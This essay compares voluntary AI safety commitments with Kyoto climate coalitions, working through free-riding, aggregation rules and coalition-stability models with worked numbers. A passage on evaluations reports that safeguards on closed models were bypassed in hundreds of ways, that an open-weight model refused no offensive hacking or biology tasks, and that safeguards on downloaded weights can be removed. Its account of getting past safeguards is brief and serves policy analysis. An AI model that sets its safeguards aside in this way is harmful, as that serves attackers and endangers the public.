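# Partial adoption of voluntary AI safety commitments, compared with climate coalitions and carbon leakage under Kyoto

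## Kyoto, voluntary AI commitments and the meaning of proportional progress

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise, not required by law, about how an artificial intelligence (AI) company will test its models, secure them, open them to audit or pace their development. Some leading companies have made such promises, while other companies that sell to the same customers have promised less or nothing. Economists have spent about three decades working out what such partial participation achieves in climate policy, where some countries accept limits on their emissions and others do not.

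If six companies in ten adopt an AI safeguard, climate economics gives several reasons to expect less than six tenths of the protection and a few to expect more. How well those reasons apply to AI depends on how far a company behaves like a country, and how far a dangerous model resembles a tonne of carbon dioxide.

### Public goods and free-riding

Suppose neighbours share a meadow that floods. A ditch would drain it for all of them, including those who did not help dig. Economists call this drainage a public good because one owner's use of it leaves no less for the others (non-rivalry) and nobody can stop an owner from benefiting (non-excludability). Free-riding means benefiting from such a good without helping to provide it.

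The meadow example comes from David Hume, writing in 1739. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reprints the passage. Hume thought two neighbours would agree to drain the meadow, because each can see that the project fails if he shirks, but that a thousand never would. Simple arithmetic shows one reason the number of owners matters. Suppose each hour of digging produces three hours' worth of benefit, shared equally among the owners. With two owners, the digger gets back an hour and a half for each hour spent, so digging is worthwhile. With a thousand, the digger gets back only about eleven seconds, although the group as a whole benefits just as much.

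In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus applies the same reasoning to countries. Let γ be the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and θ a country's share of world output, which in this simplified model is also its share of the damage. A government that considers only its own people will pay up to θ × γ to avoid a tonne, while the efficient limit for the world as a whole is γ. A country with a tenth of world output therefore stops at a tenth of the efficient price. Averaged over all countries and weighted by their size, effort as a fraction of the efficient level equals the sum of the squared shares. This is 10% for ten equal countries, and Nordhaus gets about 12% for the real sizes of national economies.

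AI safety is only partly a public good. Customers will pay for a safeguard that keeps a model from deleting their files, so the developer can sell it like any other feature. But a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the model to design a pathogen protects everybody, including people who buy from rival developers. The company that paid for it gets only a small share of the benefit, so free-riding is a much greater concern for this kind of safeguard.

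### The Kyoto Protocol

The United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) of 1992 asked industrialised countries for policies and reports but set no binding limits on emissions. Governments added binding limits in December 1997, when they adopted the Kyoto Protocol. Its Annex B sets targets for 37 industrialised countries and former communist economies, and for the European Union, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's *The Kyoto Protocol*. Together, the targets amounted to an average cut of about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012.

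Kyoto's targets varied widely between countries, and some allowed emissions to rise. Most European countries had a target of 8% below 1990 levels, while Iceland could go 10% above them. The fifteen countries then in the EU pooled their targets and redistributed them by wealth. According to the European Commission, Luxembourg had to cut emissions by 28%, while Portugal could increase them by 27%.

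Developing countries had no targets. Governments had agreed to this in 1995, before they began negotiating numbers, on the principle that rich countries had caused most of the build-up of greenhouse gases and should go first. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* recounts that the US Senate passed a resolution in mid-1997 against any treaty that left developing countries without binding commitments. The Clinton administration signed the Protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and the Bush administration rejected it in March 2001. The United States, then the world's largest emitter, gave the exemption of developing countries as one reason for staying out. Only ratification binds a country, so the American target of 7% below 1990 levels never took legal effect.

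The share of the world this left under a limit depends on whether one counts countries or emissions. Nearly every state ratified, making 192 parties, but only about a fifth of them had a target. Nordhaus calculates in the Issues in Science and Technology article that the treaty as first designed, with the United States included, would have covered 63% of 1990 emissions. The International Energy Agency's *CO2 Emissions from Fuel Combustion* (2012) lists the bound countries' actual 1990 emissions as 8,784 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 42% of the world total of 20,974 million. Their share had fallen to 27% by 2008, when the first commitment period opened, according to the IEA's *CO2 Emissions from Fuel Combustion Highlights* (2010), and it was 25% in 2010.

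Those three percentages describe the same list of countries. Their own emissions had fallen somewhat, but emissions in the other countries had risen by 86% over the twenty years, and China's had more than tripled. A coalition, meaning the group that has joined an agreement while others stay outside, can therefore lose almost two fifths of its share of a problem even if no member leaves. The European Commission puts Kyoto's coverage even lower, at about 18% of global emissions. Some of the gap probably comes from definitions, since the IEA counts only carbon dioxide from burning fuel and its list still includes Canada, which later withdrew.

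### Frontier developers and what they promise

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. For each commitment, the developers that have made it are adopters and the rest are non-adopters, so one company can be an adopter of a testing rule and a non-adopter of an audit rule.

These promises have grown rather similar. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules, including American state bills, a European code and a framework that Anthropic proposed. All nine call for a developer to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the model's dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the danger. Nearly all also call for securing the model's weights, the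 numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They differ on outside audits.

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, a developer sets a threshold in advance for the risk it would regard as intolerable. For example, the threshold might be a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The developer tests new models against that threshold before release and, where appropriate, during training. If a model comes too close, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers. If no safeguard brings the risk back under the threshold, the developer has promised not to develop or deploy the model. That amounts to a pause, which is likely to be the expensive part of the commitments. Each company sets its own threshold, with advice from governments and others, so two signatories can bind themselves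 to quite different things.

More recently, on 29 September 2026, six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

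Some voluntary commitments have become law in some places. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework. CSIS notes that both states leave outside audits optional and require developers only to say whether they used one, while Illinois has approved a bill that requires audits. Partial adoption is no longer an issue where a law imposes the same requirement on every developer, but it still is for audits in most places, for where thresholds are set, and for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up.

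### The proportionality ratio

Whether partial adoption delivers its share can be put as a single number:

**proportionality ratio = share of full adoption's benefit achieved ÷ adopters' share of the industry**

Suppose 60% of an industry adopts a commitment, and this brings 45% of the benefit of full adoption. The ratio of benefit to adoption is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the benefit is proportional to adoption. The ratio can exceed 1, for instance if outsiders copy the adopters' safeguards. It can also fall below zero if outsiders respond by taking so much more risk that everyone ends up worse off than with no commitment.

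The full benefit of the commitment is the difference in expected harm between a world where nobody adopts it and one where everybody does. If expected harm is 100 units with no adopters and 20 with full adoption, the full benefit is 80 units. Partial adoption that reduces the harm to 64 achieves 36 of those units, which is the 45% in the example. Companies also test their models for commercial reasons, and the 100 units already account for tests that an adopter would have run anyway. Crediting those tests to the commitment inflates the ratio.

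The bottom half of the fraction is just as slippery, because "share of the industry" has no single meaning. Take an invented industry of ten developers, six of which adopt, and hold the benefit at 45% throughout:

| What "the industry" means | Adopters' share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 60% | 0.75 |
| Sales | 75% | 0.60 |
| Computing power | 50% | 0.90 |
| Risk before anyone adopts | 40% | 1.13 |

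Every row describes the same invented world, but the result looks poor when the adopters' share is measured by sales and better than proportional when it is measured by risk. Counting companies is easy, but it gives a small laboratory the same weight as a large one. Sales are useful for judging whether customers will leave for a developer with fewer restrictions, and computing power is a better guide to who could train the next dangerous model. Risk is closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to know. There is some reason to think that adopters account for less of it than their size suggests, since the companies readiest to promise caution may be the ones that were already cautious. The same ambiguity applies to Kyoto, whose bound countries were a fifth of the parties and produced 42% of emissions in 1990 and 25% in 2010.

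Free-riding can pull the ratio below 1 even if outsiders don't react at all. In Nordhaus's model, a coalition that serves only its own members cuts emissions at the efficient rate times the coalition's share of world output. If that share is 60%, members cut at 60% of the efficient rate. If they also produce 60% of the world's emissions, they achieve 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the full cut. Dividing this by their 60% share gives a ratio of 0.6, ignoring the small cuts outsiders make on their own. Because members ignore the benefits to non-members, each does less when the coalition is smaller. A commitment with a fixed text avoids this problem on paper, since its requirements are the same whether a developer has two fellow signatories or twenty. In practice, this holds only if developers don't interpret the text more loosely when fewer others have signed.

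### Where the two settings differ

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, and governments know fairly well how many tonnes they emit. Under Kyoto they filed annual inventories, and the secretariat kept a log of every traded emission permit, so each country's compliance could be calculated. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that nine of the 36 countries that took part fully had emitted more than their targets, and that all 36 complied once purchased credits were counted.

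No meter of that kind exists for AI risk. Developers can measure what a model does in a test, but the chance that someone will use it to cause a disaster, and the amount by which a safeguard lowers that chance, are estimates that rest heavily on judgement. Nobody could directly measure the 45% in the worked example. AI commitments therefore tend to specify conduct, such as running tests and publishing a framework, so a developer can keep its commitments fully and still reduce risk very little. Kyoto instead specified a result and left the means to each country.

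Kyoto was also a treaty, and it bound nobody until 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of the industrialised group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A developer's safety policy takes effect whether or not other developers have one, and the developer can rewrite it. The Seoul text allows approaches to evolve and asks companies to explain changes publicly. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the White House accord creates no legally binding rules either. Still, the difference between a treaty and a promise is smaller here than it sounds. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) points out that Kyoto's targets were legally binding, but there was no effective sanction for missing them and no world government to impose one.

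The largest difference between AI companies and countries in a climate agreement may be that companies have governments above them. Under international law, a country takes on obligations only by consent, so in Nordhaus's account every climate agreement is essentially voluntary. A legislature can impose a common limit on all AI developers without their consent.

On the other hand, a government answers to at least some of the people its emissions harm, so under the formula above a large country has some motive to cut emissions alone. An AI developer lacks this reason for restraint because it answers to its owners, and most victims of a catastrophe would be neither owners nor customers. Fear of lawsuits and damage to its reputation partly compensates for this, mainly for accidents that investigators could trace to one company's model.

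A government can also legislate only within its own borders. Washington is considering whether to give the September accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Such a law would solve the problem of partial adoption among American developers, at least for what the accord covers. But it would leave a problem much like Kyoto's between American and Chinese developers, because only the American companies would be under a limit.

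## How separate efforts add up to total risk

If a limit binds American developers but not Chinese ones, the world might get most of the limit's benefit or almost none. The outcome depends partly on how rivals react and partly on how separate efforts combine into a total. Even if the other two change nothing, three careful developers out of five might provide three fifths of the protection, all of it, or none.

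### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In Hume's meadow, the drainage depends on the total hours everyone spends digging. Economists traditionally assumed that all public goods worked this way, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules that matter in practice.

Suppose a river floods the meadow by spilling over its bank, and each neighbour maintains the stretch beside his own land. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising the bank anywhere else doesn't help. This is the weakest-link rule, in which the total equals the smallest individual effort. Now suppose the neighbours need drinking water, and each digs for it. One good well serves them all, and the other holes add nothing. This is the best-shot rule, in which the total equals the largest individual effort.

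Some goods also have a threshold below which effort achieves nothing. A bridge, for example, is useless until it spans the whole river.

The economists Scott Barrett and Todd Sandler later applied these rules to global problems. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one country could do it for everyone. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the virus could spread again from the last country that still had it. Sandler also uses a softer version called the "weaker link", in which the smallest effort matters most but the others still count.

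Climate change is close to a sum, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A coalition that makes 60% of the planned cuts gets roughly 60% of the benefit, as long as outsiders' emissions stay where they were. (A tipping point in the climate would add a threshold.)

The rule also affects how tempting it is to free-ride. Hirshleifer showed that people's efforts fall less far below the ideal under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and further below it under the best-shot rule. A neighbour who neglects his stretch of the bank floods his own field too, but he can leave the well to somebody else and still drink from it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for this pattern in laboratory games where players chose one after another.

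Under the weakest-link rule, partial adoption barely reduces total risk, but the last holdout has the strongest incentive to join. That incentive is weaker for an AI developer because it would bear little of the damage from a catastrophe.

### Sorting the dangers of AI

No single one of these rules fits AI as a whole, because dangers differ in whether addressing them depends mainly on one actor's effort or needs many actors to contribute. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) lists this distinction among the important ones.

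The total risk from accidents comes closest to the sum of individual developers' risks. If a developer's chance of losing control of a model it is training or running doesn't depend on what happens at other companies, its safeguards remove a separate part of the total risk.

Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's network needs only one model that is both capable and willing. If four developers' models refuse, the attacker can use the fifth. In practice, misuse probably fits what Sandler calls a "weaker link", because some attackers will give up after a few refusals or never find the unguarded model.

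Safety research can be a best-shot problem, in which the result depends on the most successful single effort. If one laboratory finds a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, every other laboratory could use the method, provided the first shares it and the others adopt it. Outside audits may require a minimum number of participants, since a testing firm needs enough clients to pay for its staff and equipment.

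A single commitment can fall under several rules. A company's promise to test models before release may prevent some of its own accidents but do little to stop attackers who can use another company's models.

### Five developers

Imagine five developers, each with an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. A safety commitment halves that chance to 2% for any developer that adopts it. The world escapes only if all five avoid catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 minus the product of their chances of avoiding it:

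- with no adopters, 1 − 0.96⁵ = 18.5%
- with three adopters, 1 − 0.98³ × 0.96² = 13.3%
- with five adopters, 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If three of the five developers adopt the commitments, they remove 5.20 of the 8.85 percentage points of risk that full adoption would remove. That is 59% of the benefit from 60% of the developers, a proportionality ratio of 0.98.

The same three adopters get very different results under the other rules. If total risk depends only on the riskiest developer, three adopters don't reduce it, because the other two still carry a 4% risk. If one developer's safety method serves all five, a single adopter is enough for the full benefit. The table shows the share of the benefit of full adoption achieved in each case. The threshold row assumes that the commitment has no effect until four developers have adopted it and has its full effect from then on.

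| How efforts combine | 1 adopter | 3 adopters | 4 adopters | 5 adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents (close to a sum) | 19% | 59% | 79% | 100% |
| Only the riskiest developer matters (weakest link) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One method serves everyone (best shot) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing works until four adopt (threshold) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The 59% figure assumes that accidents are independent, which is doubtful. Developers train similar models in similar ways, so one hidden flaw could cause accidents at several of them at once. In the extreme case, all accidents come from one shared flaw. There is a 4% chance of a flaw that defeats every developer without the safeguard, and half the time that flaw defeats the safeguard as well. Total risk then stays at 4% until the fifth developer adopts the safeguard, when it falls to 2%, as under the weakest-link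 rule. The more flaws developers share, the further the figure for three adopters falls below 59%.

Larger risks have a similar effect. If each developer carried a 40% risk and the commitment halved it to 20%, three adopters out of five would achieve only 43% of the reduction in total risk that all five would. Preventing a catastrophe at one company does less good when another company is likely to cause one anyway.

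### When the safest developers join first

We have assumed so far that all five developers are equally dangerous, but real developers differ. The safest are likely to join first, because a commitment burdens them least.

Suppose the five risks are 1%, 1%, 2%, 8% and 8%. The total with no adopters is 18.70%, almost the same as before, and full adoption would lower it to 9.67%. If the three safest developers adopt, the total falls only to 17.04%, which is 18% of the benefit and a ratio of 0.31. If the three riskiest adopt instead, it falls to 10.58%, or 90% of the benefit, about five times as much as the three safest achieve.

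There is some evidence that safeguards are weakest among developers that promise the least. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on tests by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and the model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking tests.

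The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported more mixed results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security hole) without a stated bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested.

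This comparison covers a few companies, and they don't divide neatly into adopters and non-adopters. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Safeguards on closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, can also be bypassed. The Next Web also reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of all-purpose ways around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can at least fix such flaws after release, but Z.ai can't recall copies of GLM-5.2, and anyone who runs one can remove its safeguards.

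### Whether weaker outsiders matter

Perhaps careless outsiders matter less than the 8% developers in the example, because their models are less capable. A model that can't carry out a serious attack adds little risk, even if it attempts one. Most of the danger would then come from the leading developers, and three adopters out of five could account for well over three fifths of it.

The leaders are only a few months ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting back from a given day to when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of that day's best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Developers may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer.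 In May, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had put the average gap since January at four months.

For hacking, the gap looks somewhat wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index of hacking ability, on which Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that earlier open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in its own tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

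A few months can make a large difference to what a model can do. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on a simulated company network that an attacker must work through in 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the most capable American models 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a separate test on 41 security holes in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

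That is evidence that outsiders pose less risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A model six months behind the best one is harmless only if the best model six months ago was also harmless. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. If its true success rate is one in ten, another ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack this way.

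Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a more worrying result from October. GLM-5.3, a model well behind the leaders, was already able to take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users and turn them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

For misuse, then, the leaders' advantage mostly gives defenders time. AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Suppose defenders need a year to repair the weaknesses that a new generation of models can exploit, and every month of exposure does equal harm. Full adoption would protect them for the whole year. If three of five developers adopt and the outsiders catch up after six months, the adopters provide half of that protection, a ratio of 0.83 to their 60 percent share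 of developers. If the outsiders catch up after three months, the adopters provide a quarter, and the ratio falls to 0.42. Both ratios are higher than the zero that a strict weakest-link model would give, but they depend on defenders using the time.

Outsiders can lengthen the window themselves by delaying release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. That delay is short compared with a gap of several months, and users could remove many of the safeguards once they had the weights.

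The case for giving non-adopters less weight is stronger for accidents. A model has to be very capable before losing control of it could be catastrophic, and the leading developers will probably build such models first. If those developers are also the adopters, their share of the accident risk is larger than their share of all developers, and the result could be closer to that of the 90% coalition than the 18% one. But a slower developer without safeguards may reach the same capability a few months later, and an accident there would do just as much damage.

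## Why voluntary coalitions tend to stay small

The calculations so far took the number of adopters as given, but each developer decides for itself whether to adopt. Its decision depends on what the others would do if it adopted and if it didn't. Economists have modelled this decision for countries since around 1990. In their simplest models, only two or three countries join the coalition, however many countries there are.

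### Stability conditions from cartel theory

The theory began with cartels, which are groups of firms that produce less so that the price rises. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studies an industry where some firms form a cartel and the rest sell as much as they profitably can at the cartel's price. The outsiders earn more than the members because they get the higher price without cutting their own output. In 1950, the economist George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers, writing that other firms would give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation."

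This seems to doom any cartel, but a member that leaves also affects the price. With one firm fewer holding back, the price falls, and the leaver may earn no more outside than it did inside. d'Aspremont and colleagues turned this into two conditions:

- **Internal stability:** no member would do better by leaving, given that the group would then have one member fewer.
- **External stability:** no outsider would do better by joining, given that the group would then have one member more.

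A coalition that meets both conditions is stable. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel, though it may be tiny. In their example, the stable cartel has three members whenever the industry has at least four firms, so 97 firms in an industry of 100 would stay outside.

### The participation game

Environmental economists applied the same conditions to treaties, with cuts in emissions taking the place of cuts in output. In the first stage of the game, each country decides on its own whether to join. In the second, the members choose the cuts that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself. When deciding whether to join, a country compares the payoffs it would expect in the second stage as a member and as an outsider.

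Harstad gives a version that can be solved by hand. Suppose every country already makes the cuts that are worthwhile for it alone, and let x be any further cuts it makes. These cost it bx²/2, so each extra tonne costs more than the last. Each tonne that another country cuts is worth c to it. Then:

**payoff = c × (other countries' further cuts) − bx²/2**

An outsider makes no further cuts (x = 0), because they would cost it more than it gets back. In a coalition of m members, each extra tonne that one member cuts is worth c to each of the other m − 1. Members keep cutting until the cost of the last tonne, bx, equals that combined benefit, (m − 1)c, so each cuts x = (m − 1)c/b. Each member therefore cuts more in a larger coalition, which increases both the benefit to everyone and the cost of membership.

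With ten countries and b = c = 1, each member of a group of four cuts 3 units. It gains 9 from the other three members' cuts and pays 4.5 for its own, for a net gain of 4.5. If it quits, the other three reduce their cuts to 2 units each, so it gains 6, pays nothing and is better off outside. In a group of three, a member gets 2 whether it stays or leaves.

| Members | Cuts per member | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
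|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 |

If all ten countries join, each gets 40.5, compared with zero without an agreement. But any one of them could get 72 by staying out while the other nine cooperate.

The limit of three comes from comparing what a member saves by leaving with what it loses. It saves (m − 1)²/2 by making smaller cuts itself. It loses one unit of cuts from each of the other m − 1 members, because each member of a smaller group cuts less. The saving is larger than the loss when m − 1 is more than 2. Other values of b and c multiply both sides by the same amount, so they don't change the limit. Doubling climate damage, for example, makes both the agreement and free-riding more valuable.

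### Three tenths of the countries, a fifteenth of the cuts

A coalition of m members makes m(m − 1) units of cuts, and all n countries together would make n(n − 1). If three of ten countries join, they make 6 of the 90 units that all ten would make, or 6.7%. Dividing that by their 30% share of the countries gives a proportionality ratio of 0.22.

This example has no leakage, since the outsiders emit what they would have emitted anyway. The shortfall occurs because members ignore the benefits to outsiders, as in Nordhaus's model. In a coalition of three, each member considers only two of the nine other countries its cuts help, so it cuts 2 units instead of 9. The shortfall is somewhat smaller after subtracting costs, because the first cuts are the cheapest. The three members then achieve 12% of the possible net gain, which is 0.40 times their share of the countries.

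If each member instead promises a fixed 9 units, regardless of how many others sign, three members deliver 27 of the 90 units. That is 30% of the benefit and a ratio of exactly 1. AI safety commitments seem closer to this case because their texts are fixed.

No country in the model would sign such a promise. With three members, each would pay 40.5 for its own cuts and gain only 18 from the other two. A country that left would save the whole cost and lose nothing, because the others would keep making the same cuts. The same is true of smaller fixed pledges. The group of three holds together because the remaining members cut less when one leaves, and a fixed pledge removes that reason to stay. A company that keeps a costly fixed pledge must have some other motive, such as its reputation or its staff's convictions.

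### How robust is the result?

In the early 1990s, several economists found that voluntary environmental agreements attract few countries or achieve little. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1991) found that stable coalitions exist but contain few countries, except where countries do each other little harm. *International Environment Conventions* (Hoel, 1992) modelled a hundred countries that differed in how much they cared about the environment, and only two cooperated. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found in two different models that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. A review of this work, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), put the typical coalition size at two or three countries,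 with a maximum of four when costs and benefits are both quadratic.

Real agreements are much larger. Kyoto set targets for 37 countries, and nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement of 2015. Harstad points out that these two treaties are almost the only evidence on global climate agreements, which is one reason economists rely so much on theory. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, describe laboratory experiments with the game as giving moderate support to the prediction of low participation. The number three is probably better read as a measure of how strong the temptation to free-ride is than as a forecast.

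Karp and Simon also showed that the size of a stable coalition depends on the shape of the cost curve. They assumed that benefits are proportional to total cuts. Under that assumption, no stable coalition has more than three members if the cost of cutting an extra tonne rises at a steady or increasing pace, but a stable coalition can be of any size if the cost curve flattens out somewhere.

Climate coalitions tend to stay small because a country usually gains too little by joining. It first has to raise its own emissions cuts to the level of the existing members, which costs it more than it gets back. The enlarged group then cuts a little more, which benefits the newcomer. Where the cost curve is flat, for example because a clean technology becomes worthwhile at a certain price, one extra member can lead every member to cut much more, which makes joining much more rewarding.

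An all-or-nothing choice is an extreme case. Suppose each of ten countries can cut one unit or none, and each unit benefits every country by 1 but costs the country that makes it 3.5. A group of four is worthwhile because each member gains 4 and pays 3.5. If one leaves, the other three would each pay 3.5 to gain 3, so they stop cutting and the leaver gets nothing. No member gains by leaving, so the group holds together. The four members make up four tenths of the countries and deliver four tenths of the benefit of full participation, a ratio of 1.

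A higher cost makes the stable group larger but reduces the benefit of cooperating:

| Cost of one unit | Stable group | Net gain it achieves | Net gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten countries cooperate only where cooperation brings little benefit. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved more generally that the largest number of countries that can sustain full cooperation shrinks as the total gains from cooperating grow. Depending on the problem, that number can be below three or at least two hundred. Barrett also found that it makes little difference if countries always keep the promises they sign, because they can still refuse to sign.

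### What a leaver expects the others to do

In the basic game, a country that leaves expects everyone else to stay. Hoel's two-country result rests on this assumption. Hoel also tried a weaker condition, under which a country joins if the agreement leaves it better off than no agreement. That would make sense for a country that fears its refusal would prevent any agreement. Under this condition, half of the hundred countries would agree to halve their emissions.

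Farsighted countries fall between these cases. They consider whether their own departure would lead others to leave. In the ten-country example, a group of four is unstable because one member can leave and the other three will stay together. A group of five is stable. If one member left, the remaining four would be unstable, so another would leave and the group would shrink to three. The first country to leave would then get 6 as an outsider, but it gets 8 by staying.

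By the same reasoning, a group of eight is stable, though groups of six or seven aren't. Eight members out of ten would make 62% of the full cuts, a ratio of 0.78. This version of the game assumes that a country can't rejoin after leaving. Countries won't necessarily form a group of eight, since groups of three and five are also stable.

Long commitments can also enlarge coalitions. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2012) models countries that negotiate over emissions but not over investment in clean technology. A country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tighter limit at the next negotiation. Countries foresee this and invest less when a negotiation is near. A long agreement avoids this disincentive, which economists call a hold-up problem.

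If one expected member stays out, the others may prefer a short agreement so that they can bring that country in next time. But under a short agreement they invest less and emit more, which harms the country that stayed out. This makes free-riding less attractive, so a large coalition can form and sign a long agreement. In a reply, the economist Eichner showed that this works only under fairly narrow conditions. If a clean technology that countries can build quickly is cheap enough, the hold-up problem no longer matters and the large coalition collapses.

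According to Harstad's survey, altruism helps if it influences the decision to join a coalition. But if it influences how much members do after joining, it can shrink the coalition, because outsiders can rely on the members' generosity.

### Deep agreements and broad ones

An agreement can also attract more members by asking less of them. Hoel's example shows the trade-off under the weaker condition for joining. Members all cut by the same percentage, and the countries that care least about the environment drop out first as the terms become stricter. Hoel's formula gives approximately these results:

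| Cut by each member | Share of countries that join | Fall in total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 9% |
| 25% | 85% | 21% |
| 44% | 67% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

No group of countries would accept a cut of more than 50%. The largest total reduction comes from a cut slightly below 50%, which two thirds of the countries accept.

Modest terms allow larger coalitions in the basic game too, even though all its countries are alike. *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) drops the assumption that members do everything that would benefit the group, since real treaties rarely ask for that much. In Harstad's version, members give each other's interests a weight w between 0 and 1. Each then cuts w(m − 1)c/b, and the coalition is stable with up to 1 + 2/w members. The limit is three at w = 1, as before, and five at w = 1/2. At w = 2/9, all ten countries join.

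At each of these limits, every member cuts 2 units. The lower weight reduces each member's cut, but the larger membership raises it by the same amount. Total cuts therefore rise from 6 units with three members to 10 with five and 20 with ten, still far short of the 90 units that full cooperation would bring. The proportionality ratio stays at 0.22 throughout, because modest terms attract more members without making each of them cut more.

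Harstad uses this to explain the move from Kyoto to Paris. Kyoto's negotiators bargained over binding targets for a limited group of countries. In Paris, each country set its own contribution, which resembles a lower w, and 195 parties signed. Harstad argues that wider participation justifies weaker commitments when many important countries are still outside the agreement and few are certain to join whatever the terms. Both conditions fit the 2010s better than the 1990s, because emerging economies had grown and some of Kyoto's members were unwilling to continue.

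Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, also favour loose agreements. In their model, these attract more members than strict ones and raise total welfare, but they don't last as long.

This argument has a limit. If w is zero, each country promises only what it would have done anyway, so the agreement adds nothing however many countries sign.

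The Seoul commitments on AI resemble Paris more than Kyoto because each developer sets its own risk threshold, which probably helped attract signatories. Whether the looser terms were worthwhile depends partly on how many developers would have accepted stricter ones. If Harstad's model is applied to five developers, with restraint in place of emissions cuts, all five join at half weight and produce 10 units of restraint. If four would have joined on any terms, a full-weight agreement among them would have produced 12.

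### Developers as players

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of free-riding on others' safety investments, a problem similar to the free-riding in these climate models. But AI developers differ in several ways from the identical countries in the basic game, and these differences don't all have the same effect on coalition size.

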